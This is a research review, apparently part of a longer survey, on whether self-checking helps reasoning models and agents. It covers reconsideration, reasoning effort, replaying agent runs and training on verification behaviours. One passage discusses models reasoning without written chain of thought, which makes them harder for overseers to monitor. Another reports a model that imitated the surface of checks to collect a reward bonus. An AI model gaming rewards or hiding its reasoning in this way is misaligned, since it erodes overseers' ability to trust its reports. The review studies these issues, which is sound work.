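A model sometimes drops its method partway through a solution and tries another, often after writing "wait". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to label such shifts in more than a million solutions. Most of the solutions came from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 20 stages of RL training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour.

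Overall, 2.57% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Most of that gap comes from task difficulty, because about 83% of the shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved.

| Task | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
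| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points (not significant) |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% | almost none |

In mathematics, the gap between solutions that change approach and those that don't shrinks from 18 points to 8 when the comparison is between solutions to the same problem. A model is more likely to change approach when its first one is failing, so the remaining gap does not show that changing approach is harmful.

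Forcing the model to reconsider, by contrast, was associated with higher accuracy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro generated a solution, then queried the model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger where the model's word choices had been most uncertain. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour.

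Reconsidering also turned many right answers wrong. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts in mathematics, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These were 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so by the earlier formula for when checking helps, the same rates would lower the accuracy of a model that was already right more than about half the time. The second attempts may also have improved because of the extra text or a repaired answer format. Every sentence the researchers added asked for reconsideration, so the experiment cannot separate these effects from reconsideration itself.

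### Reasoning effort in agents

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before responding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares two levels of this setting while keeping the scaffold and benchmark the same. It covers three Claude models with no extended reasoning and with high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. The higher setting raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 comparisons.

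According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. That overstates the result, because the 21 comparisons that did not favour higher effort include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would favour higher effort by chance, so 15 is weak evidence of harm. The result is better read as showing no reliable benefit. "High" effort was also modest for the Claude models, at up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at a time, whereas Qwen3-8B in Kang and colleagues' study averaged about 15,000 tokens per mathematics problem.

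In the same data, models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. But raising a given model's effort often did not help, so part of that correlation probably reflects differences between the models.

Reasoning can also help an agent less than it helps a model solving a mathematics problem, because the agent often lacks information that it can get only by acting. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, for example, written reasoning mattered much less than the information in the prompt. More effort may also help an agent by changing the actions it takes. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised one coding model's effort, it took more steps and inspected its changes more often.

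The Leaderboard's four models all date from 2025, so its count may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can do more without written reasoning, which should narrow the gap between low and high effort on moderately hard tasks. They may still need longer written reasoning on harder tasks.

### Checks that leave no text

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning (called chain of thought, or CoT) by stopping it from producing any before its answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. It uses prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent written reasoning, and it uses the time people need for a question as one measure of difficulty.

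Models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as one reason why overseers can learn less from what models write. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

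The trend seems to follow from general improvements in models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes to their architecture also improve it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that prediction and unwritten reasoning improve together.

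A model that can solve such a problem silently can presumably also repeat a calculation or compare two results silently, so a transcript without a visible check does not prove that the model didn't check. But the tests measure only what models can do when they are unable to write, so they don't establish how often models check silently when they are free to write.

If a model checks its answers without writing the checks down, checking could appear useless even when it helps. Suppose a model checks every answer, which raises its success rate from 60% to 80%, but writes the check down in only half of its runs. Runs with and without a visible check would both succeed 80% of the time, so comparing them would show no benefit from checking. Suppressing the written check could also have little effect if the model still checks silently. The problem is probably worse for stronger models, which can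 do more without writing.

A written check also may not show how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid written reasoning, and that this happens more often on harder problems. In those cases, the model must have reached the answer some other way than by the steps as written.

Checks that use tools are easier to count than checks such as redoing a sum, which an agent can do without writing anything down. An agent must take an external action to learn what a compiler or a website would return. A complete transcript will show that action unless the scaffold runs the check in a separate module, as Trae may have done.

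## Replaying a run to find the steps that mattered

When an agent checks its work by running something, the check appears in the transcript as an action. Researchers can restart the run from there, with or without the check. Bogdan and colleagues did this for single sentences of a model's reasoning. Replaying an agent's actions is harder, because researchers must also restore the files, web pages or database records that the agent has changed.

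### Restarting from a saved point

A replay has four steps:

1. Return the environment to its state just before the action, by loading a saved copy or by repeating the recorded actions from the start.
2. Execute either the original action or an alternative.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own until the run ends, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Do this many times for each action and compare the success rates.

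The result is a contrast, the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. With four alternatives, a₁ to a₄, it is

contrast = p(original) − ¼ [p(a₁) + p(a₂) + p(a₃) + p(a₄)]

where p is the probability that the run succeeds after that action. If the original action leads to success 50% of the time and the alternatives 20%, 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the contrast is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. Everything before the action is identical in all the continuations, which is not true of two separate attempts at the same task.

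Researchers have to rerun the original action too, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens in 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issue refunds, recall products and correct stock records. When they restarted these runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Comparing a new action only with the recorded failure would therefore credit it with recoveries that would have happened without it.

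In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about a refund. Replacing the email with a correct one led to success in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five when the agent's own email was rerun. One model instead proposed changing the refund issued one step earlier. That change led to no successes in five continuations, while rerunning the original refund led to three. This difference suggests that the changed refund was harmful, whereas comparing it only with the recorded failure would have shown just that it didn't help.

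### How many continuations a single step needs

The agent in the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time with a check and 45% without it. With one continuation of each kind, there is a 33% chance that only the checked run succeeds, an 18% chance that only the unchecked run succeeds, and a 49% chance that both have the same outcome. The measured effect is therefore +100, −100 or 0 percentage points, although the true effect is 15. With 16 continuations of each kind, the standard error is still about 17 points, and reducing the 95% margin of error to 15 points takes about 84 of each.

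In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested how reliable replay is in practice. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, doing chores in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. Zhang chose four points in each of 43 runs, or 172 in all. At each point, Zhang ran 16 continuations from the original action and 16 from each of four alternatives the model had proposed. Zhang then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

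If replay measures real effects, the two sets should agree. The table compares different amounts of data from one set with all 16 continuations per action from the other.

| Continuations per action | Agreement on size (Pearson) | Agreement on order (Spearman) | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 |

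Both correlations are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. A few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation uses only the order of the 172 points. The gap probably arose because most effects were close to zero, so noise determined their order. Replay with 16 continuations can probably pick out a few points that mattered a lot, but it cannot rank the rest.

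The order was more reliable within single runs. Among 150 pairs of points that shared a run, the same point mattered more in both sets for 103 pairs, where chance would give about 75. This excludes another 108 pairs that were tied in at least one set.

Only three of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero in the second set of continuations, and one in the first. Zhang used a cautious method that combines the worst cases of five intervals, so a less strict method would find more. But the intervals were typically 59 points wide, so most of these steps could have had a large effect or none.

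A measured effect of zero is not evidence that a step had no effect. In an earlier round with three continuations per action, every continuation failed at 1,184 of 1,768 points, but three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. About 31% of the points had a non-zero effect, but this does not show that 31% of the steps mattered. A single lucky success among the 15 continuations at a point is enough to produce a non-zero effect, and the count was close to what chance alone would give.

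### Changing the action and choosing the point

Zhang also tested whether replay could rescue 30 failed runs. In each run, Zhang used three scores to pick among the four points: the model's confidence in its action; implicit credit, which is based on the probability the model assigned to the action when given the run's outcome; and a rating by a larger language model. For comparison, Zhang also picked a point at random.

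At the selected point, Zhang took the alternative with the most successes in the first set of continuations and measured its success rate in the second. Using the same set to choose the alternative and measure its success rate would inflate the result. If four alternatives each have a 5% chance of success and are each tried 16 times, the highest observed success rate will average about 11% by luck.

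| How the point was chosen | Success after the new action | Success after the original action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |
| Lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest rating | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |

At the steps with the lowest confidence, the new action raised success by 8.54 points over a rerun of the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. This is evidence that changing the action helped, but not that the score is a good way to choose where to change it, because a new action might have helped at almost any step.

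To test whether the choice of point mattered, Zhang compared success after the new action at the scored points and at the random points. Success was 3.33 percentage points higher at the scored points, but the interval runs from −2.1 to 13.3, so the advantage could be zero or large. The implicit credit score is not independent support, because it gave the same point as the confidence score in 23 of the 30 runs.

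Breaking down the 8.54 explains much of its difference from 3.33. Averaged over all four points in each run, a new action gained 3.75 points. Another 2.45 points arose because the original actions succeeded less often than average at the low-confidence points, which left more room for improvement. Only the remaining 2.34 points arose because new actions succeeded more often at the low-confidence points than at an average point.

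Even the benefit of the new actions may be less stable than it first appeared. In the original data, picking the alternative with the most earlier successes added 7.5 points over taking the first one listed. Zhang later collected new continuations for the same 30 failures and used the score to choose from nearly all the points in each run. The same comparison then showed a gain of 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8. Both the data and the choice of points changed, so this is not a strict repetition.

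### Deleting a step in hindsight

A method that needs less computation is to delete a step from a successful run and repeat the remaining recorded actions. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to label steps as necessary or redundant. It also deletes any later actions that are impossible without the step. If the task still succeeds, it labels the step and those later actions redundant. The method needs no new output from the model, so it runs on ordinary processors.

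One of their examples is a run in which the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table.

| Actions | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Go to drawer 1 and open it | The drawer is empty | Redundant |
| Go to drawer 2 and open it | The drawer holds a spoon | Redundant |
| Go to the countertop and take the knife | The agent has the knife | Necessary |
| Go to the sink and clean the knife | The knife is clean | Necessary |
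| Go to the side table and put the knife down | The task is done | Necessary |

The task did not require opening either drawer, so the labels are correct in hindsight. But the agent didn't know where the knife was, and a drawer is a sensible place to look. If the knife had been in drawer 1, the same action would have been necessary. The shortened run goes straight to the countertop only because Wen and colleagues replay the recorded actions instead of asking the agent what to do next.

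They recognise this problem for actions that only gather information, such as examining an object. Deleting such an action never makes a later recorded action impossible, so the test cannot show whether it was needed, and they label all of these actions necessary by default. This rule does not cover opening a drawer, because that changes the drawer, even though the agent opened the drawers to see what was inside.

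A deletion test can wrongly classify a useful check as redundant. In the Coq run described at the start, deleting the first compile command leaves the corrected proof and the final compile command in the transcript, so the run still succeeds. But the error message from that first compile led the agent to the correction.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids this mistake by letting the agent react. It describes deleting one document from an agent's search results and replaying the run from that step. The agent may search again, find the same fact elsewhere or give a wrong answer. If researchers average over the agent's randomness, the change in outcome measures what the document contributed.

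### What a check is worth when it finds no error

Most checks, like the search of the empty drawer, find nothing. The agent runs a test, the test passes, and the agent submits the work it would have submitted anyway. The check's value comes from other cases, in which it would have found an error.

Suppose an agent finishes 100 solutions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and tests each one. The tests expose 12 of the wrong solutions, and the agent repairs six of them. Testing raises the success rate from 80% to 86%, even though 88 of the 100 tests found no error. It would therefore be a mistake to remove an agent's tests because most of them find nothing.

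Replaying one of those runs would not reveal this value, even from a point before the test, because restoring the state also restores the solution, which is already right or wrong. If the solution is right, an accurate test will pass in every continuation, and the measured effect will be zero however many times researchers repeat the replay. The agent cannot know in advance whether its solution is right, so to measure the value of its decision to test, researchers have to average over many saved points, including some where the solution is wrong.

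A passed test may also stop the agent from revising a correct solution and breaking it, or lead the agent to submit a wrong solution that it would otherwise have improved. Replay could measure both effects by comparing what the agent does after a pass with what it does when it receives no result. Deletion could not measure either effect because it leaves the agent's later actions unchanged.

### What a successful repair shows

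In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would turn failed runs into successes. They had a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run, then recomputed the later steps. If at least one correction led to success, they called the step causally responsible for the failure.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
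| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| Total | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

A genuine repair shows that the agent could still have succeeded if it had taken a different step at that point. This is useful for debugging, and a transcript alone cannot show it.

But a successful repair does not show that the original step caused the failure. Bonagiri and colleagues report no reruns of the original steps, so some of the repaired runs might have succeeded without any correction. Their rule also allows three tries per step, which makes a chance success more likely. If a restarted run succeeds 10% of the time whatever the correction, at least one of three tries will succeed 27% of the time. With six steps and 18 tries, that rises to 85%.

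The program benchmark also shows that a repair can succeed without identifying a faulty step. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of its failures there, about twice CausalFlow's rate. Its changes were larger, so they are weaker evidence of where the original solution went wrong.

Some of the repairs are uncertain because the researchers could not execute the corrected runs on the two web benchmarks, so a language model predicted whether they would succeed. After checking 30 repairs from each of these benchmarks by hand, the researchers lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The prompts for proposing corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the answer was removed, the repair rate fell by 21 points on SealQA Hard, which is nearly all of the reported rate there if both figures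 cover the same runs. It fell by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and did not fall on the other two benchmarks. Many of the repairs on web questions may therefore depend on knowledge that the agent would not have in practice.

Canale and Soulis ran a better-controlled version of this test. They showed 13 models each failed run and asked for one replacement action. Depending on the model, the replacements raised success by 32 to 51 points over a rerun of the agent's own action. But a successful replacement may still compensate for an earlier mistake instead of correcting it.

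Their results also bear on the view that new information is what matters. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order, gained 41.1 points on average, compared with 46.5 for those that redid the faulty operation. In 17 of the 33 failures at the hardest level, the agent had never opened an attached image. These failures were easier to repair than the others at that level, with gains of 50.2 points compared with 27.6, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. The models also knew that the run had failed, so they could choose exactly what the agent should read. A general habit of reading more would probably help less.

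Timing seems to matter too. When models supervised the same runs live, without knowing the outcomes, GPT-6.1 Sol prevented the fewest failures. It tended to step in earlier than the other four supervisors, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% of theirs. Canale and Soulis suggest that the agent could still make the same mistake later, even with the information it had read.

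### What limits replay

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computing required. Zhang's 27,520 continuations used a small model and covered only 172 points in runs of a text game, but they took 28 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and produced 82 million tokens. Software-repair runs are much longer, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* researchers decided against replaying theirs because of the cost.

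Many environments are also hard to restore. A simulated household always returns to the same state, but a live website may have changed, and nobody can unsend an email to a real customer. Wen and colleagues count web search among the tasks that allow replay, which is true only if the search index stays the same. Canale and Soulis repeated every recorded action and confirmed that each result matched the original exactly before they changed anything. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that one earlier method, REFLECT, does not measure how faithful its replays are or specify how it restores the earlier state.

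The contrast also depends on how good the four alternatives are, so the same action can look valuable in one comparison and worthless in another. In the earlier round, Zhang had to leave out 266 of 2,034 points because the model could not produce four different valid alternatives, even after up to 300 tries. The model was more confident in its actions at those points, so the measurements provide little evidence about its most confident steps.

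The agent that continues the run also matters. A weak agent may fail even after a good action, and a strong agent may recover from a bad one. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which solved 92% of one family of tasks on its first attempt. Only three of its failures recurred reliably, and even those runs succeeded in 60% to 80% of continuations when they reran the agent's original action. As agents improve, more of their failures may be due to chance, with no single step that would reliably have changed the outcome.

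### Replaying verification steps

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replaying verification steps in particular. Its agent answers questions that require facts from several passages. The agent can search, read a passage, verify whether a text supports a claim, or give its final answer. At selected decisions, including decisions to verify, the system restores the state of the tools. It then runs the chosen action and an alternative once each, and lets the same model finish both runs.

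The system picks the alternative without looking at the agent's choice. Otherwise it could make a bad choice look good by comparing it with a worse alternative. A run counts as successful only if the answer is right and the agent cites all the necessary evidence.

Meng and colleagues used the measured differences as rewards in training. On MuSiQue, one of their question sets, the full method had a success rate of 36.82%, with a typical spread of 1.17 points between repeated training runs. The rate fell by 1.10 points without the rewards for verification, by 1.18 without those for searching, and by 0.68 without those for reading. These drops are small given that spread. They also come from comparing trained models, so they do not measure how much a verification step changes the run in which it occurs.

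Researchers could still answer that question with this design, because estimating an average effect takes far fewer continuations per point than estimating the effect at one point. If the two success rates were 60% and 45%, one pair of continuations at each of 1,000 points would measure the average effect to within about 4 percentage points.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on the tests that coding agents run. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied checked almost every complete solution, so if researchers replaced one test with another action, the agent would probably run the test a step later, and the two sets of continuations would hardly differ. Researchers would have to block testing for the rest of the run, or let the agent test but hide the results from it.

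## Training agents to imitate successful behaviour

Prompts and replay change what an agent does in a particular run. To make a change last, developers can train the behaviour into the model. They usually collect transcripts from a stronger agent (the teacher), keep those that show the behaviour, and fine-tune a weaker model (the student) on them. The student may learn to check its work as usefully as the teacher does, or it may only learn to run tests and write that it is verifying something, while ignoring the results.

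### Imitating, rewarding the outcome and rewarding the behaviour

In SFT, the student learns to predict each step of a transcript from the steps before it. For a step y that follows a history x, training reduces

loss = −log π(y | x)

where π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's step. The loss is the same whether or not that step helped the teacher succeed.

Imitation makes running checks easier to learn than using their results. Suppose the training transcripts contain 100 checks, and the teacher finds no error and moves on in 90 cases, but finds an error and repairs it in the other 10. A student that always moves on after a check will match the teacher in 90 cases. To match the other 10, it has to read the result, work out what went wrong and write a repair, which may be beyond its ability.

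RL on outcomes ignores how the transcript looks. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at one question, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A check becomes more common only if attempts that contain it tend to do better than the others. But this kind of training cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries, which was why Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with examples before RL.

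A developer can also add a bonus to R whenever a judge finds the behaviour in an attempt. This rewards the behaviour even if it does not help.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) compares the first two approaches for teaching self-correction. Kumar and colleagues found that SFT on examples of correction had two weaknesses. The mistakes in the examples differed from the model's own, and the model often learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. RL on the model's own attempts removes the first weakness, because the model practises on its own mistakes. The second can persist under ordinary RL, so they modified the training to avoid it.

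Later work also suggests that rewarding outcomes is not enough to make reflection useful. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, then examined the problems it could solve only after training. Verification, backtracking and similar behaviours had contributed little to those successes. The trained model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. The researchers gave it feedback on those failures and asked it to revise its answers.

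| Feedback | Revisions judged valid | Questions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is wrong | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The solution is wrong, and here is the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 36.5% | 55.4% |

These results fit the view that correction depends on useful information, in this case about where the reasoning went wrong. However, a detailed critique may also supply part of the solution, so the last row may overstate the benefit of finding the error alone.

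### Four behaviours of search agents

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) tried all three kinds of training on agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each step, the agent reasons, then either searches, summarises what it has found so far, or answers.

To choose the behaviours, they took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, got wrong. A language model compared the two attempts at each question and explained why one had succeeded. It then extracted behaviours from the explanations, and a stronger model merged them into four:

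- information verification, which checks a finding against several sources and cites evidence;
- authority evaluation, which notices conflicts between sources and prefers the more reliable ones;
- adaptive search, which narrows or broadens the search in response to earlier results;
- error recovery, which recognises a mistake or a failed search and changes course.

Capability confounds this comparison because every success came from the stronger model, Gemini, and every failure from the weaker one, Qwen. Any behaviour more common in Gemini could have ended up on the list. Jin and colleagues also measured the behaviours in four models and found that the better models showed them more often, but capability could explain that too. The list is therefore a set of hypotheses, which the training experiments test.

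For those experiments, Gemini made ten attempts at each of a large set of questions, and a language model labelled the behaviours in every transcript. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on different selections of these transcripts. Each selection contained about 20,000 steps, each used as a separate training example. They then gave every fine-tuned model the same 300 rounds of RL, rewarding only right answers.

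| Training transcripts | Average steps | Right answers in the transcripts | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Chosen at random | 4.6 | 40.0% | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Right answers | 3.9 | 100% | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 6.8 | 49.8% | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 7.6 | 0% | 9.3 | 23.5 |
| All four behaviours, right answers only | 5.9 | 100% | 11.3 | 23.6 |

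The score is the average accuracy on three benchmarks: GAIA (tasks for a general assistant), WebWalkerQA (questions whose answers are several links deep in websites), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

Training on transcripts chosen only for their correct answers produced 6.1 of the 8.4 points of improvement over RL alone, so most of the improvement did not require selecting for behaviour. But 86% of those transcripts contained information verification and 28% contained error recovery, so the experiment compares models trained on some examples of each behaviour with models trained on more.

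The cleanest comparison is between the last row and the row for right answers, because every transcript in both sets reached a right answer. Selecting for the behaviours as well as right answers raised the final score from 20.0 to 23.6. More than two-thirds of this gain came from GAIA, where the student answered 26 of 103 questions correctly instead of 18. On WebWalkerQA, the difference was one point.

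Jin and colleagues report a single score for each training set, so it is hard to tell how much retraining on the same data would change the results. The model trained on a mixture of right and wrong answers should score between the models trained on only right and only wrong answers, but it scored more than a point below both. Differences of about a point therefore probably mean little.

### Why wrong answers did no harm

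Transcripts with wrong answers prepared the student as well as transcripts with right ones. Gandhi and colleagues had found the same for Countdown puzzles. Jin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning behaviours matter more than whether the answer is right.

This is less surprising given that the transcripts were split into steps, with each step used as a training example. A wrong transcript averaged 7.6 steps, and only the last gave the wrong answer. The others, about seven in every eight examples, were searches and reasoning by a strong model, and many may have been sensible. The student could learn to search from these steps and then learn to answer during RL, which rewarded only right answers. Before RL, the students trained on wrong answers had the lowest score of the fine-tuned models. The result shows that a wrong ending does little lasting harm, but not that the quality of the individual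 steps is unimportant.

A second student, Llama-3.2-3B, also benefited. Its score was 3.0 before any training, 14.3 after RL alone, and 19.3 after training on behaviour-rich transcripts and RL. For the version trained on right answers, the paper gives an overall score of 13.3, but that version's three benchmark scores average 17.4. If the benchmark scores are correct, selecting for behaviour added about 2 points for Llama, rather than 6.

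The benefit was also smaller on easier searches. On seven sets of questions that require combining a few facts, training on behaviour-rich transcripts improved on RL alone by only 6.2% in relative terms. Randomly chosen transcripts for these questions averaged 2.5 steps and showed error recovery 4.3% of the time, so agents had little use for error recovery.

### Longer transcripts and harder questions

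Transcripts selected for behaviour were longer, averaging 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those selected for correct answers. An agent can recover from errors or resolve conflicts between sources only when they arise, so the selection probably favoured difficult questions, on which the teacher had to keep searching.

A student trained on such transcripts sees many more examples of what to do after a search fails. It may learn to keep trying, which could raise its score even if it never evaluated a source properly. Jin and colleagues report that fine-tuning on behaviour-rich transcripts made the student take more steps and made it more likely to solve a question at least once in eight attempts. During RL, its choices also stayed more varied than those of the model without SFT. Jin and colleagues attribute the final scores to this greater exploration. That is plausible, but longer transcripts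 without the four behaviours might also have encouraged exploration.

Length cannot explain the whole pattern, since random transcripts were longer than those with right answers but led to a lower score. The student's grasp of the output format also explains little. The model without SFT began RL with many invalid actions, but it learned the format within 20 rounds and still ended with a much lower score.

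To separate the effect of behaviour from that of length, researchers could build another training set from right answers, with the same average of 5.9 steps but without at least one of the behaviours. They would also have to match the questions, because a different mix of tasks can produce a gain as large as the one Jin and colleagues found for behaviour, with little visible change in how the agent works. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that selecting tasks by difficulty alone, which excluded tasks on which every attempt had the same outcome, raised the success rate from 54.2% to 57.8%. The student averaged 94.6 turns before the selection and 93.6 after, and the length of its reasoning also barely changed.

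The student models were also far weaker than the agents developers now use. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may gain a lot from training on examples of how to continue after a failed search, but a stronger agent may already be able to do that.

### Rewarding the behaviours directly

Jin and colleagues also measured how RL without any SFT changed these behaviours in Qwen. In one version, the reward depended only on the answer, while another added 0.1 for each of the four behaviours that appeared in an attempt.

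| | Before training | RL on answers | RL with behaviour bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Adaptive search | 18.2% | 21.5% | 82.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |
| WebWalkerQA accuracy | 15.3% | 26.1% | 15.4% |
| GAIA accuracy | 3.9% | 16.3% or 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

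Under RL on answers, accuracy rose while three of the four behaviours became rarer, so the improvement didn't depend on showing those three more often. This doesn't show that the behaviours were useless, especially error recovery, because the model made fewer invalid actions as training went on and so had fewer mistakes to recover from.

The bonus made every behaviour much more common, but accuracy on WebWalkerQA was 10.7 points lower than with RL on answers and almost exactly what it had been before training. The evidence of harm on GAIA is much weaker. Jin and colleagues report a score of 16.3% for RL on answers in this comparison but 11.7% in their main results. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it corresponds to 12 of the 103 questions and agrees with the overall score of 13.9, while no whole number of questions gives 16.3%. If so, the model trained with the bonus answered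 only four fewer GAIA questions correctly, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jin and colleagues infer that the model learned to imitate the surface of the behaviours to collect the bonus. The formula for A suggests another explanation. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly in all eight attempts, but shows all four behaviours in four of them and none in the others. The rewards are 0.4 and 0, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into scores of +1 and −1. Without a bonus, four right answers and four wrong ones would produce the same scores. On questions that the model cannot answer, a small bonus therefore affects training as strongly as a right answer would, and there are many such questions for a weak model.

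A different way of adding the bonus might therefore have done less damage. The experiment still shows that a model can display all four behaviours often and search badly.

Jin and colleagues' example of a successful run raises a similar doubt about the imitation-trained student. The task was to find how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne. Under information verification, the student's reasoning mentions checking a quotation against an article by someone called Greetham. Under authority evaluation, it mentions a government database of aquatic species. Neither is related to acne. Both sentences, and the one for adaptive search, repeat illustrations of the behaviours from earlier in the paper.

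The student may have memorised its training data, or the illustrations may have been added to the example by mistake when the researchers prepared it. The searches were relevant and the final answer was right. But if the student did write the reasoning, this is a clear case of a student reproducing the words of a check that was unrelated to its task.

### Rewarding what a step achieves

A judge can instead ask what each step contributed. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a method that sorts an agent's actions into four roles. Each role has a fixed value that the method adds, with a small weight, to the ordinary outcome score:

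- decisive progress, such as picking up the object the task requires (+1);
- useful exploration, such as opening a container for the first time (+0.5);
- harmless steps that achieve nothing (−0.1);
- regression, such as a wrong purchase or a repeated search that reveals nothing new (−0.5).

An action's role can change over time. Reading a file is exploration the first time but a regression once the agent already knows its contents. The model therefore cannot keep earning credit by repeating a check, provided the judge detects the repetition. The method also adds these values after comparing the attempts at one question, so a small correction stays small relative to the difference between success and failure.

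The results below are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Household tasks | Search questions | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| Outcomes and one progress score per step | 84.8% | 45.9% | 72.1% |
| Outcomes and roles | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| Outcomes and roles, unreliable judge | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |

The household and shopping figures are averages of ten training runs, so they are much more reliable than a result from one run. Most of the gain came from penalising regressions. Success on household tasks was 81.4% without that penalty and 85.8% without the bonus for exploration. The approach depends on the judge, as replay studies of step scores would suggest. With the unreliable judge, the model did worse on two of the three benchmarks than it did with no step rewards. *TRIAGE* also acknowledges that assigning roles does not identify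 causes.

### What students take from a transcript

Several studies of reasoning have examined which features of an example a student model needs. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that error-free steps, longer answers or the usual keywords of reflection were not enough to teach good reasoning. Student models could learn from examples with wrong calculations inside the steps, but they needed the steps to follow from one another across the whole solution.

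However, examples do not have to be complete. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on segments of long solutions worked as well as elaborate methods of filtering them. The two findings would be compatible if a student model learns from the connection between a step and what came before it. A coherent segment preserves that connection, while Cai and colleagues' failed experiment removed it by attaching backtracking examples to the wrong puzzles.

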